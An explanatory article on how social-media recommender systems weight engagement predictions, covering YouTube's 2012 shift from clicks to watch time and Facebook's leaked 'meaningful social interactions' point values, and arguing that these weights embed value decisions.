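# How engagement weights in recommender systems came to carry value decisions nobody made outright

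## How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. Recommender systems fill YouTube's home page, TikTok's For You page and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X, and shops, news sites and music services use them too. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system often runs without a query, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes. Search results have to fit the words the user typed, but a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

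Companies keep many details of these systems private, but the outline is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found the same basic design in all the major news and social media recommenders about which public information exists. For each item, software predicts the user's reactions, multiplies each prediction by a number called its weight, and adds up the results.

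### Gathering candidates and predicting reactions

A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so the system narrows the pool in stages. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) lists these as moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Moderation filters remove items that break the platform's rules, or flag them for a lower position later. Candidate generation then picks out items the user might plausibly want. On a service built around following, these are mostly new posts from followed accounts. On other services, a small, fast model makes a rough first selection. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual number of candidates at about 500. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports closer to 2,000 at Pinterest,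 the image-sharing service.

To rank posts, a feed uses machine-learning models that estimate, for each candidate post, a set of engagement signals, meaning recorded user actions such as a click, a like, a comment, a reshare or a minute watched. The signals that Instagram's engineers examine include likes, comments, saves, follows, taps on the author's profile and the time a user will spend on the post (Chen, Wang and colleagues, *Baseline and Incremental*, 2026). Engineers train these models on records of past behaviour, so each estimate reflects how similar users reacted to similar posts. The estimates are rough for any single person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1 in 100 recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 in 100 on TikTok.

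### The formula

The ranking score of an item is the weighted sum of its predictions:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is one prediction, either a probability between 0 and 1 or an expected amount such as seconds of viewing. Each w is the weight for that prediction. The system sorts the candidates by score, highest first. A weight can be negative. Instagram, for example, has counted a predicted tap on "See Fewer Posts Like This" against a post. Platforms also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for posts that probably lead to an ad farm. Re-ranking then adjusts the sorted list, often to stop one author or topic from filling the screen.

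A real instance came out of TikTok in 2021, when Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported for the New York Times on an internal document written for the company's employees. Gizmodo reprinted its equation, which in slightly tidier notation runs:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article on the leak, interprets P and E as a model's predictions and V as the value the company places on each action. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, read the equation the same way and write w for V. The document calls the equation "highly simplified", and the printed version gives no numbers for the V terms, so it shows how TikTok combines predictions and values but little about its priorities. According to Smith, the document names four goals for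 the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. None of these is a term in the equation, which includes only liking, commenting and playing. Any connection between those actions and the four goals must be in the V numbers.

Twitter went further in 2023 and published its formula with the weights filled in, the first major platform to do so, as Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

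### Two posts, two sets of weights

Suppose a feed has only two signals, likes and comments, and two posts to put in order. Post A has a 0.20 chance of a like from this user and a 0.01 chance of a comment. Post B has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a comment. (Real probabilities are usually much smaller.)

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 30 |
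|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

With both weights at 1, post A ranks above post B, 0.21 to 0.07. Raising the weight on comments to 30 puts post B ahead, 0.65 to 0.50. The predictions of how the user will respond to each post are the same in both cases, and the only difference is one number in a configuration file.

Post A leads by 0.15 on likes and trails by 0.01 on comments, so the order flips when a comment's weight passes 15 times that of a like. Only the ratio between the weights affects the order, so weights of 2 and 60 would give the same result as 1 and 30. Ratios on this scale are realistic, since Facebook in 2018 gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like.

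Equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones. In this example, likes are far more common than comments, so giving both a weight of 1 produces a feed ranked mostly by likes. Adding watch time makes the problem clearer, because someone has to decide how many seconds of viewing are worth one like, and that number changes if the engineers measure in minutes.

Suppose post A is a photograph of a neighbour's garden and post B is a jab at a politician. Any comment weight above 15 ranks the jab first for this user and for everyone with similar predictions. The engineer who raised the weight may have wanted livelier conversation among friends and never thought about politics. If people set the weight for other reasons and nobody decided how it would affect which posts people see, that effect is an unchosen value decision. But someone at the company may have noticed the effect and accepted it,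 in which case the value decision was chosen. The formula alone cannot show which happened.

### Choosing what to predict

A company makes three separate decisions in building a ranking: which signals to predict, how to weight them, and which measures will determine whether a change goes live. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals for regulators and designers, makes a similar distinction. It recommends that platforms publish their input data, their weights and the metrics they use to judge product teams. A platform could publish every weight without explaining why it chose them.

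Companies want advertising revenue and users who are happy and come back, but nobody can trace how one post at one moment affects any of these. Engagement can be measured immediately for every post, so platforms use it as a proxy for these goals. They could in principle ask people whether they enjoyed each item. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy knew of no platform that does so after every item, though some run surveys on a smaller scale.

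Stated preference is what people say they want or value when asked, and it can differ from what their clicks suggest. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives the examples of a user who replies to a post out of anger, clicks on it to find out what it is about, or watches a video out of temptation. Some signals are better evidence of what users value than others, and a like is stronger evidence than a click. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* explores ranking posts directly by stated preference. Most feeds instead use the signals they have and rely on the weights to correct for the weaker ones.

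### Choosing the weights

According to Narayanan, Facebook's engineers set nearly everything in the feed's ranking by hand in 2010. They used a formula to estimate how close a user was to the person posting, and a table of numbers that favoured photos over text. Machine learning later took over the predictions, but the weights on likes, comments and reshares were still set by hand.

The split exists because engineers can check a prediction against what users do, but can't check a weight that way. If a model gives a post a 20 percent chance of a like, they can gather many such posts and count the likes. Zhou and colleagues write that there is "no ground-truth 'correct' setting" of the weights, and that their effects show up only once real users see the result. Milli, Belli and Hardt treat the choice of how far to rely on likes, clicks or shares as a question about what the designer values.

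The division persists in new designs. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026), a paper from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, describes a re-ranking system in which a generative model builds the list item by item, much as a language model builds a sentence. A second model scores whole lists to train the first. It predicts a separate value for each engagement signal and adds them up using a "manually specified business importance weight" for each. The software learns a different set of weights, which balance the training of the prediction models against one another, but people set the business weights. Only the list-building model runs after training, so the business weights influence the feed through what that model has learned and no longer appear as separate numbers. The paper reports only offline tests, with all the business weights equal, so it is evidence of how engineers still design these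 systems and not of how a live feed behaves.

Engineers at the companies that run live feeds have described how the weights are set. Zhou and colleagues write that weight tuning "remains largely manual" and typically takes weeks to months from idea to launch. The weights then often stay unchanged for long periods while engineers keep replacing the models that make the predictions, so a weight chosen for one model's predictions ends up multiplying another's. Changes to the screen have a similar effect. Thorburn and colleagues point out that if designers enlarge the like button, more people press it and a like is weaker evidence of what they value. Milli, Pierson and Garg write that weights are usually chosen through a mixture of live tests, user surveys and employees' judgement. Shopping sites work in a similar way. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for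 E-Commerce* (2026) reports tuning weights with offline tests and several live variants. The weights in its formula add up to one, so giving more weight to predicted clicks or purchases means giving less to something else.

Some companies use software to choose some or all of the weights. Chen and colleagues, who built the ranking system for Instagram's Feed at Meta, report that its score is a formula rather than a learned function, but that the weights are found by a search procedure called Bayesian optimisation. The procedure tries settings on live traffic and uses the results to pick the next ones, aiming to raise a few headline metrics. Because it tunes all the weights together, adding a term shifts the balance among the others. Pinterest has a system that picks two of its weights afresh for each request, from 49 possible pairs, while staff choose the overall trade-off between saving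 a post and browsing related ones. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts the weights on clicks, purchases and price in steps of 0.05, up to six steps either side of a default.

When a search procedure finds the comment weight, people decide which metrics to use, and the weight follows from those metrics. Perhaps no employee ever had a view on what a comment should be worth.

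### Choosing what to launch

Companies judge most changes to a feed with A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a system and compare the groups on chosen measures. One group might get a comment weight of 30 while another keeps the old weight of 1, and the company might count how many people in each group open the app on a given day. Because the groups are random, engineers can attribute a large enough difference to the weight.

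The differences that count are often small. Pinterest's per-request weights raised successful sessions, its core measure of engagement, by 0.13 percent, which Zhou and colleagues present as a significant gain. Metrics also conflict. One version may bring more saves but fewer visits to related posts, and Zhou and colleagues describe decision makers choosing between such results without a clear view of which trade-offs were available. They are choosing between metrics, and may not discuss which posts would rise or fall as a result.

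A/B tests are good at catching effects that appear quickly in individual users' behaviour. They are worse at catching slow effects because companies make many other changes in the meantime. Narayanan reports that Facebook ran one test long enough to find that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, but companies reserve tests of that length for a few important decisions. *Better Feeds* adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which gives the teams little reason to wait for slower effects.

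Effects on society as a whole are even harder to measure. If a new weight made political argument nastier across a country, people in the comparison group would live in that country too, and the two groups might keep opening the app equally often. Narayanan calls such harm impossible to measure this way even in theory. That holds for the ordinary test that divides users at random, but it may be slightly too strong in general, since a company could in principle change the feed in some regions and not others. A comment weight that increases daily visits will pass the ordinary test whatever it does to the tone of public discussion, unless the company also measures tone.

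## What YouTube's own accounts show: from clicks to watch time

In March 2012 YouTube changed the objective of its recommender system (the quantity the system is built to increase) from views to watch time, the minutes a user spends watching. YouTube announced the change, explained it to video makers, and kept discussing it for years, so there is an unusual amount of evidence. Almost all of it comes from the company, and much of it from Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011 and later became a vice president of engineering. He made some of his statements within weeks of the change, but the longer ones date from 2015 onwards, when he already knew that the change had worked out well for YouTube.

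### What maximising views had produced

In 2008 YouTube recommended the same popular videos to everyone, and few people watched them, Goodrow recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), a post on the company's blog. By 2011 the company had a machine-learning system whose objective, he told Shubhi Tandon of *Businessworld* magazine, "was to maximise the number of video views". Views rose sharply, and the team was pleased because YouTube measured its success by views. In January 2012 YouTube was still celebrating four billion views a day on its official blog.

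When the team looked at whole viewing sessions, some of those with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. Goodrow's example is a user who searches for a boxing match and clicks on a thumbnail of a knockout punch, but finds a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user gives up after 30 seconds or a minute and tries another video. In the version he gave Tandon, the user clicked on four videos before reaching the real footage, and the system counted every click as a success. Because misleading videos drew clicks, a system trained to maximise clicks showed more of them. By 2021 Goodrow was telling the story about a Wimbledon match, so it is probably an illustration of a pattern rather than a record of one session.

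The best-known case at the time was the "reply girls", women who posted responses to popular videos, copied the originals' tags so their own videos would appear beside them, and used thumbnails showing cleavage. In a 2012 radio interview from WNYC Studios, Goodrow said YouTube had not made its change only in reaction to them, and that his team had been working on it since the previous year.

### The argument for watch time

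Goodrow argued that watch time is a better proxy for value than clicks. He told Tandon that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube they must be getting more from it. On the radio he compared the old system to a camera shop that recommends whichever model sells most, and the new one to a shop whose customers report back on how much they liked the camera. The comparison overstates watch time a little, because it measures how long viewers stayed rather than how much they liked the video.

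Goodrow put the proposal to YouTube's leaders in a September 2011 email that began, "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." The email appears in *Measure What Matters*, a book on goal-setting by the investor John Doerr. A critical blog post based on the book's account, *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, says Goodrow needed six months to win the argument. His business case was what Doerr calls a virtuous cycle, in which satisfied viewers watch longer, longer viewing brings more advertising, and advertising money attracts more people to make videos.

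The reason it took six months is less clear. Goodrow told Tandon that the whole company had focused on raising views, and he was now asking it to deliberately cut them by a large amount in a single day. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) mentions data analysis and countless meetings. Neither article quotes a colleague who opposed him, so they record Goodrow's side of the dispute but few of the objections.

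### The switch and its results

YouTube told video makers in advance that it would change how it ranked recommendations. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, published on YouTube's UK blog on 12 March 2012, compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. YouTube wrote that from the following week it would still look at clicks, but engagement, particularly time watched, would become "the leading indicator". In terms of the ranking formula, YouTube moved weight from clicks to engagement and kept both signals.

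Business Insider dates the switch to 15 March. Views fell by about 20 percent in a day. Goodrow said he swung between pride and panic until the figures showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising significantly. He told Tandon it was the second-largest increase in watch time YouTube had seen. Some video makers lost much of their audience and advertising income. One called to say, "I'm gonna have to go back to work!" Goodrow thought the man had been making misleading videos.

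In August, Eric Meyerson, YouTube's head of communications with video makers, set out the reasons in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. He wrote that more viewing was a sign of happier viewers, and that it gave video makers more engaged audiences and YouTube's partners more chances to earn revenue. He also wrote openly that YouTube had a lot of growing to do "to become the most important media in more people's lives." People watched over four billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day.

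The company extended the change to search that autumn. *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*, dated 12 October 2012 on YouTube's creator blog, reported that experiments had produced "less clicking, more watching".

These results show that the system achieved its new objective. They are weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because the reported gain was in minutes watched, the measure YouTube had chosen to stand for value. The steady number of visitors is some evidence too, since people who felt worse served might have stopped coming. But the 2012 posts include no survey of whether viewers were more satisfied, and Goodrow later conceded that watch time could fail as a proxy. In AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, he described flicking through television channels late at night, watching something to the end, and wishing the next day that he had gone to bed or read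 a book.

### How minutes entered the training

The clearest technical account came four years later. Google's paper *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that uses one neural network to generate candidate videos and another to rank them. The ranking network learns from impressions, which are occasions when YouTube showed a user a video. A minority of these impressions led to a click.

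An ordinary click model learns to predict the probability of a click, p. Suppose the model sees N impressions that look alike to it, of which k led to clicks. Training searches for the value of p that makes the loss, a penalty for bad predictions, as small as possible. The usual loss is:

−[k × log(p) + (N − k) × log(1 − p)]

It is smallest when p/(1 − p), the odds that the model assigns to a click, equals k/(N − k), the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks.

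YouTube's engineers changed one thing. They weighted each clicked example by the minutes the user went on to watch, and left every unclicked example with a weight of 1. If T is the total number of minutes watched across all the clicks, the loss becomes:

−[T × log(p) + (N − k) × log(1 − p)]

At the minimum, the slope is zero, so T/p = (N − k)/(1 − p), which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = T/(N − k). The odds the model learns are now minutes watched divided by the number of unclicked impressions.

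If 1,000 impressions lead to 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing, the ordinary loss gives odds of 20/980, or about 0.02, and the weighted loss gives odds of 100/980, or about 0.10. The true average is 0.10 minutes per impression, so the weighted model's odds can serve directly as an estimate of expected watch time per impression. The odds equal the true average divided by (1 − P), where P is the share of impressions that users click. At a click rate of 2 percent, the estimate is only 2 percent too high, but at 50 percent it would be double the true figure.

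The weighting can reverse the order of two videos. Suppose one is a one-minute clip that everybody who clicks watches to the end, and the other is a 20-minute video that people abandon after five minutes:

| | Impressions | Clicks | Minutes per click | Odds, ordinary loss | Odds, weighted by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute clip | 1,000 | 60 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 20-minute video | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.102 |

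The clip easily ranks first by clicks, but the long video ranks first by expected watch time, even though three times as many people chose the clip and all of them finished it. A one-minute clip can never get more than a minute of watch time per click, so this can happen without any engineer preferring long videos.

In *YouTube 'Suggested Videos' Now Favor Longest-Watched*, a news report on the March change, Lauren Indvik wrote that it seemed to penalise people who made shorter videos. YouTube had told them that it didn't matter whether a video lasted a minute or an hour. Meyerson gave a better answer in his August post, writing that the system also counted the viewing that followed a video, so a short clip could earn credit by keeping someone on the site. He added that padding a video could backfire because viewers would leave. Both points reduce the advantage of longer videos, but the weights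 in the 2016 loss count the minutes spent on the clicked video itself, which still favours length whenever viewers stay long enough.

Covington and Adams justify the choice much as Goodrow had, arguing that ranking by click rate promotes deceptive videos that people do not finish. They add that engineers kept adjusting the final ranking with A/B tests, but that it was generally a simple function of expected watch time. The decision to favour watch time was therefore in the training data, and someone reading only a formula for combining predictions would not have seen it.

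### A billion hours a day

After watch time became the software's objective, it became the company's too. According to the blog post that retells Doerr's book, YouTube's technical leader Shishir Mehrotra announced a target at a leadership meeting later in 2012: a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, recalled the mood in a passage that MediaPost quotes: "They thought it would break the internet!" She supported the target because it was clear and measurable.

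YouTube reached it in October 2016. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of the same book, describes about 150 small changes that each affected watch time by 0.2 percent. If all of them were gains and they compounded, they would have added about 35 percent. Nobody needed to make a large decision about what people should watch. The team sometimes accepted changes that reduced watch time in the short term, but it always calculated the loss first, and so weighed YouTube's other aims against watch time.

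YouTube publicly described the result as a measure of enjoyment. Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, wrote that people were spending their billion hours "rewarding their curiosity", discovering music and keeping up with the news. The blog post on Doerr's book, however, blames the billion-hour target for drawing young men towards far-right videos, a claim that researchers have since tested by auditing live recommendations.

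Nine years after that post, Goodrow had to defend the goal under oath. In February 2026 he testified in a Los Angeles trial in which a 20-year-old woman accused Meta and YouTube of damaging her mental health. *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (The Star, 2026) reports that he told the jury "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and said it was designed to give people the most value. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) also reports that he defended the goal as a measure of user value. His testimony is consistent with what he had argued since 2012, but it's hard to reconcile with Meyerson's August post, which said YouTube's suggestions focused on videos that "increase the amount of time" people would spend watching. Meyerson had every reason to be plain because the post was for people who wanted to know how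 to get their videos recommended, whereas Goodrow was a witness for a company facing damages and had obvious reasons to stress value over minutes.

### Surveys and further objectives

YouTube had already begun to add other measures by the time it hit its target. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that, according to a spokeswoman, the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

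In his 2021 post, Goodrow explains that YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars and then why they chose that rating. Only videos rated four or five stars count towards what the company calls "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so YouTube trains a model on the responses it gets to predict how everyone else would rate a video, and the ranking uses these predicted ratings alongside its other predictions. Engineers check the model against real answers held back from training.

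In 2019 Zhao and colleagues at Google published a fuller description, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*. It divides the objectives into engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. One model predicts them all, and the system combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, whereas the feeds described earlier use a weighted sum. People tune the weights by hand, so seven years after the switch to watch time, employees still decided how much each objective should count. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers in arguing that YouTube continued to put engagement ahead of people's well-being. The published design omits the values of the weights, so it can't settle whether Mozilla is right.

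Bergen and Shaw also reported, citing people familiar with the company's plans, that YouTube was working on two new internal metrics. One was total time on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. YouTube had not yet decided how to define quality. The company used such metrics to guide search, advertising and staff pay as well as the feed. YouTube declined to comment on either metric.

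Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that asking viewers would not be enough, because people who watch extremist channels tend to like them. On the five latest videos of one channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, likes outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to 1. Surveys can show when viewers regret wasting time, but they are much less useful when viewers enjoy a video that harms other people.

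Goodrow made a similar point in 2021, writing that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but that YouTube still does not want to recommend them. For news and information, human evaluators judge how authoritative a video is and whether it is "borderline", meaning close to breaking the rules. YouTube uses models to extend these judgements to the whole site and demotes the videos they classify as borderline. It began doing this in 2019 and reports that the demotions cut US watch time on such videos by 70 percent, counting only videos it had recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. When Tubefilter (2021) asked Goodrow a user's question about watch time and retention, he answered that satisfaction came first "after responsibility".

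Unlike in 2012, YouTube named a class of content that it wanted people to see less of, and set a target of keeping borderline views from recommendations below 0.5 percent of all views. The company presents this as compatible with its business interests. Goodrow reports that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, and he argues that borderline videos lose money because advertisers avoid them.

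YouTube last stated its objective on 1 September 2026, when Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery there, named long-term user value, judged by whether people come back and feel that YouTube delivered it. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said in an interview that PPC Land reported. The weights differ between people and change over time for the same person. Time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may be more informative on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals* (2026) quotes Beaupré explaining that YouTube considers the share of a video that people watch as well as the minutes, since five minutes of a two-hour video may mean something different from five minutes of a five-minute one.

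Even when the weights vary, employees still choose the measures used to judge them. Beaupré gave no numbers, and PPC Land points out that his interviewer also worked for YouTube. A month later, YouTube publicly made another choice. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, reports that recommendations for Shorts, YouTube's short videos, would now favour those made by the people posting them and reduce the reach of accounts that collect other people's work.

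### Reasons on record and effects left out

Three reasons for the 2012 switch recur in these accounts: viewers would get more value, misleading videos would lose their advantage, and longer viewing would bring in more money. The emphasis depends on the audience. Meyerson mentioned revenue twice when writing to people who earned their living from YouTube. Goodrow told Business Insider in 2015 that the more time people spent on the site, the more advertisements they would see. In his 2021 post for the general public, he explained the switch by value alone and mentioned advertising only as a reason to demote borderline videos.

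In 2012 YouTube did warn that some videos would lose views, and it answered worries about video length. But its posts of March, August and October contain nothing about news or politics, whether the videos that held people longest were accurate, or how much viewing might be too much. They are short notices to video makers, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody raised these matters internally. At the 2026 trial the plaintiff's lawyer produced internal documents that cited outside research on the harm of watching for too long. Other documents the lawyer produced discussed addictive features, according to ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily on platforms*. Press reports of the trial don't date any of these documents, so the documents can't show what anyone at YouTube knew when the company switched to watch time.

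Goodrow has described YouTube's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Asked on the radio in 2012 whether the algorithm could defeat cleavage, he replied that "the users themselves are defeating it" and that YouTube merely kept track of what they watched. But he told Tandon that the 2011 system was like a rocket booster that would go fast in "whatever direction you point it in", and that his team had pointed it the wrong way. Beaupré gave the first kind of explanation in 2026, when he denied that YouTube pushes long videos and said that people watching on televisions want them and the recommendations follow. PPC Land contrasts this with its own earlier report that YouTube had redesigned the home page to give long videos fewer places and Shorts more, and notes that nobody outside the company can separate what viewers wanted from what the design encouraged.

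## How Facebook set the points for meaningful social interactions

YouTube publicly explained its change of objective but kept its weights private. Facebook's weights came out in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the US securities regulator and to Congress. Seventeen news organisations obtained redacted copies. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released some of the originals through Gizmodo in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. These included parts two, four and five of an internal series about the points score that Facebook introduced in 2018, but not parts one and three, which contained sensitive information about the company. Most of the numbers therefore come from newspaper reports, which disagree in places.

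### Five likes for an emoji

In 2016 Facebook gave users five emoji as alternatives to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking formula counted each emoji reaction as five likes (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Washington Post).

Facebook weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a like. The reason on record is that an emoji takes an extra step, which Facebook's engineers took as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Posts that drew many emoji also tended to keep people engaged. This argument is about how strongly people felt, so it applies to anger as well as to love. It doesn't explain why the weight was five rather than two or ten, and Merrill and Oremus report no calculation behind the figure.

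The documents suggest a second reason. Facebook repeatedly set very high weights on new features that it wanted people to adopt. Counting an emoji as five likes encourages people to use it, because posts that attract emoji rise in the feed, more people see others using them, and anyone who wants a large audience learns to post things that provoke them. Merrill and Oremus infer this motive from the pattern across several features and don't quote anyone deciding it for the emoji, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the effort argument. The two reasons would justify different weights. An engineer who cared about effort would want the weight to match what an emoji reveals about the user, while one who cared about adoption would want it high at launch and lower once people used the feature regularly.

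An employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could open "the door to more spam/abuse/clickbait inadvertently". A colleague replied, "It's possible." Facebook meanwhile told the news site Mashable that it weighted the emoji just "a little more than likes". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, encouraged people to use the angry emoji to show that they disliked something, although under the formula they would then see more posts of the same kind. Facebook gave the angry emoji a positive weight until September 2020.

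### Up to six hundred for live video

Live video is a clearer example of Facebook using a weight to support a product launch. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook wanted people to stream, so it favoured live video over photos and text with a weight that "could go as high as 600 times". If that number multiplied a post's whole score, it would have raised a live video from a hundredth of a photo's score to six times the photo's score. They do not say which streams received the full 600 or when Facebook first set it.

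In Facebook's public explanation, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of its main feed, News Feed, wrote that live videos often lead to discussion and on average draw six times as many interactions as regular videos. But a feed that ranks posts by predicted interactions already gives live video credit for those extra comments and likes. A further multiplier in the hundreds needs another justification, and the only one in the reporting is that Facebook wanted to get people streaming.

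Somebody set the multiplier for live video, although Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that by 2018 Facebook no longer set weights by hand for types of item such as photos and videos, because the prediction models would learn which types people preferred. He may be describing the core formula, and the multiplier may have been in another part of the ranking. Facebook capped it at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. By then, staff had linked the higher figure to the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos. The company did not answer the Post's questions about the multiplier.

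### A fall in posting, and a month to respond

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that "original broadcast" posts, such as the paragraph and photograph someone puts up when their dog dies, had also been declining for years. Nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline, and people inside the company feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

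One data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the amount of video and other professional material was probably part of the cause. Facebook responded by ranking posts by how much interaction they would produce between people, especially people who knew each other.

The News Feed team adopted this goal in November 2017 and wanted a score ready by the end of the year. In her CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz quotes a question in an internal note of 21 December about how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month". The result was meaningful social interactions, or MSI, a points score for likes, reactions, comments and reshares.

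### The point table

The newspapers agree on these values for early 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 |
| Reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

According to Metz, a comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, regardless of its meaning. "You people make me sick" would therefore qualify, but "Congratulations to you both" would not. A reshare or message could also qualify by including a photo or video.

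Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 if their only connection was a shared group and 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, nearly twice as much as a friend's "love" at full value.

Press accounts differ on other entries. Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation. Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for an RSVP but also list "reply to an invite" at 5, so the documents may have distinguished between kinds of reply. Metz's figure comes from a list that the December note labelled final for the first half of 2018, which is a reason to prefer it for that period.

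The value of a short comment is less certain. Merrill and Oremus report that even a one-character comment counted as much as 15 likes until Facebook changed the rule in 2020. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, an unsigned summary of the newspaper reports, says text comments in January 2018 were worth 15 to 30 points, depending on length. Merrill and Oremus also report that Facebook cut the value of an emoji to four points in 2018, so the five points shown in the table applied for only part of that year.

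Reshares have caused the most confusion. In both newspapers' versions, a reshare with nothing added earned 5 points, and only a significant reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Narayanan writes that Facebook gave reshares 30 times the weight of likes, without making this distinction.

Facebook added up the points after people had acted to measure whether the new feed was working. It also used them to rank posts before anyone acted, as weights in the usual sum of predictions. In Narayanan's reconstruction, which he offers as his best understanding of the leak, the only other step is adjusting that sum for closeness between users. Staff could therefore judge a change to the ranking by a score built from much the same weights as the ranking itself. If a weight was wrong, the score would contain the same mistake and so wouldn't reveal it.

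### What the survey decided

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries, asking "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive". Their main answer was that who they interacted with mattered more than the kind of interaction. Metz reports that Facebook used this to adjust the multipliers for closeness, so those multipliers had some basis in what people said they preferred.

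The gaps between 1, 5 and 30, however, came mainly from earlier experiments in which some posts had received "a little more likes" and others "a little more comments". Facebook's data scientists used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write, given the feedback on their previous posts. If comments did more than likes to get people posting again, a comment would earn more points.

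On this evidence, the 30 points for a comment partly reflected how much comments encouraged their recipients to keep posting. This made sense for a company worried about a decline in posting. But the feed used the points to choose what everyone else read, and a reader may not care whether the author of a news story feels encouraged to write another.

The exact numbers probably didn't come from the experiments either. Metz does not give the experiments' estimates, so we can't tell from her account whether they supported 30 rather than 12 or 50. She describes a process of trial and error and human judgement, which is consistent with the round figures. An emoji was also already worth 5 points before the survey.

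The survey had some influence on the scale as well as on closeness. According to the note, it helped "validate" and "fine tune" the data scientists' findings. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. That would explain why a plain reshare earned only 5 points, but it makes the 30 points for a reshare with a few words of text harder to explain.

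Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit institute Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Its questions about the feedback people gave and received could help Facebook compare a comment from a sister with one from an old classmate, but they were little help in deciding how to rank a newspaper's story with strangers arguing in the comments. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, doubted that the basic assumption held everywhere. He said people in Myanmar saw Facebook more as a news service than as a network of friends.

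### A family photo and a disputed news story

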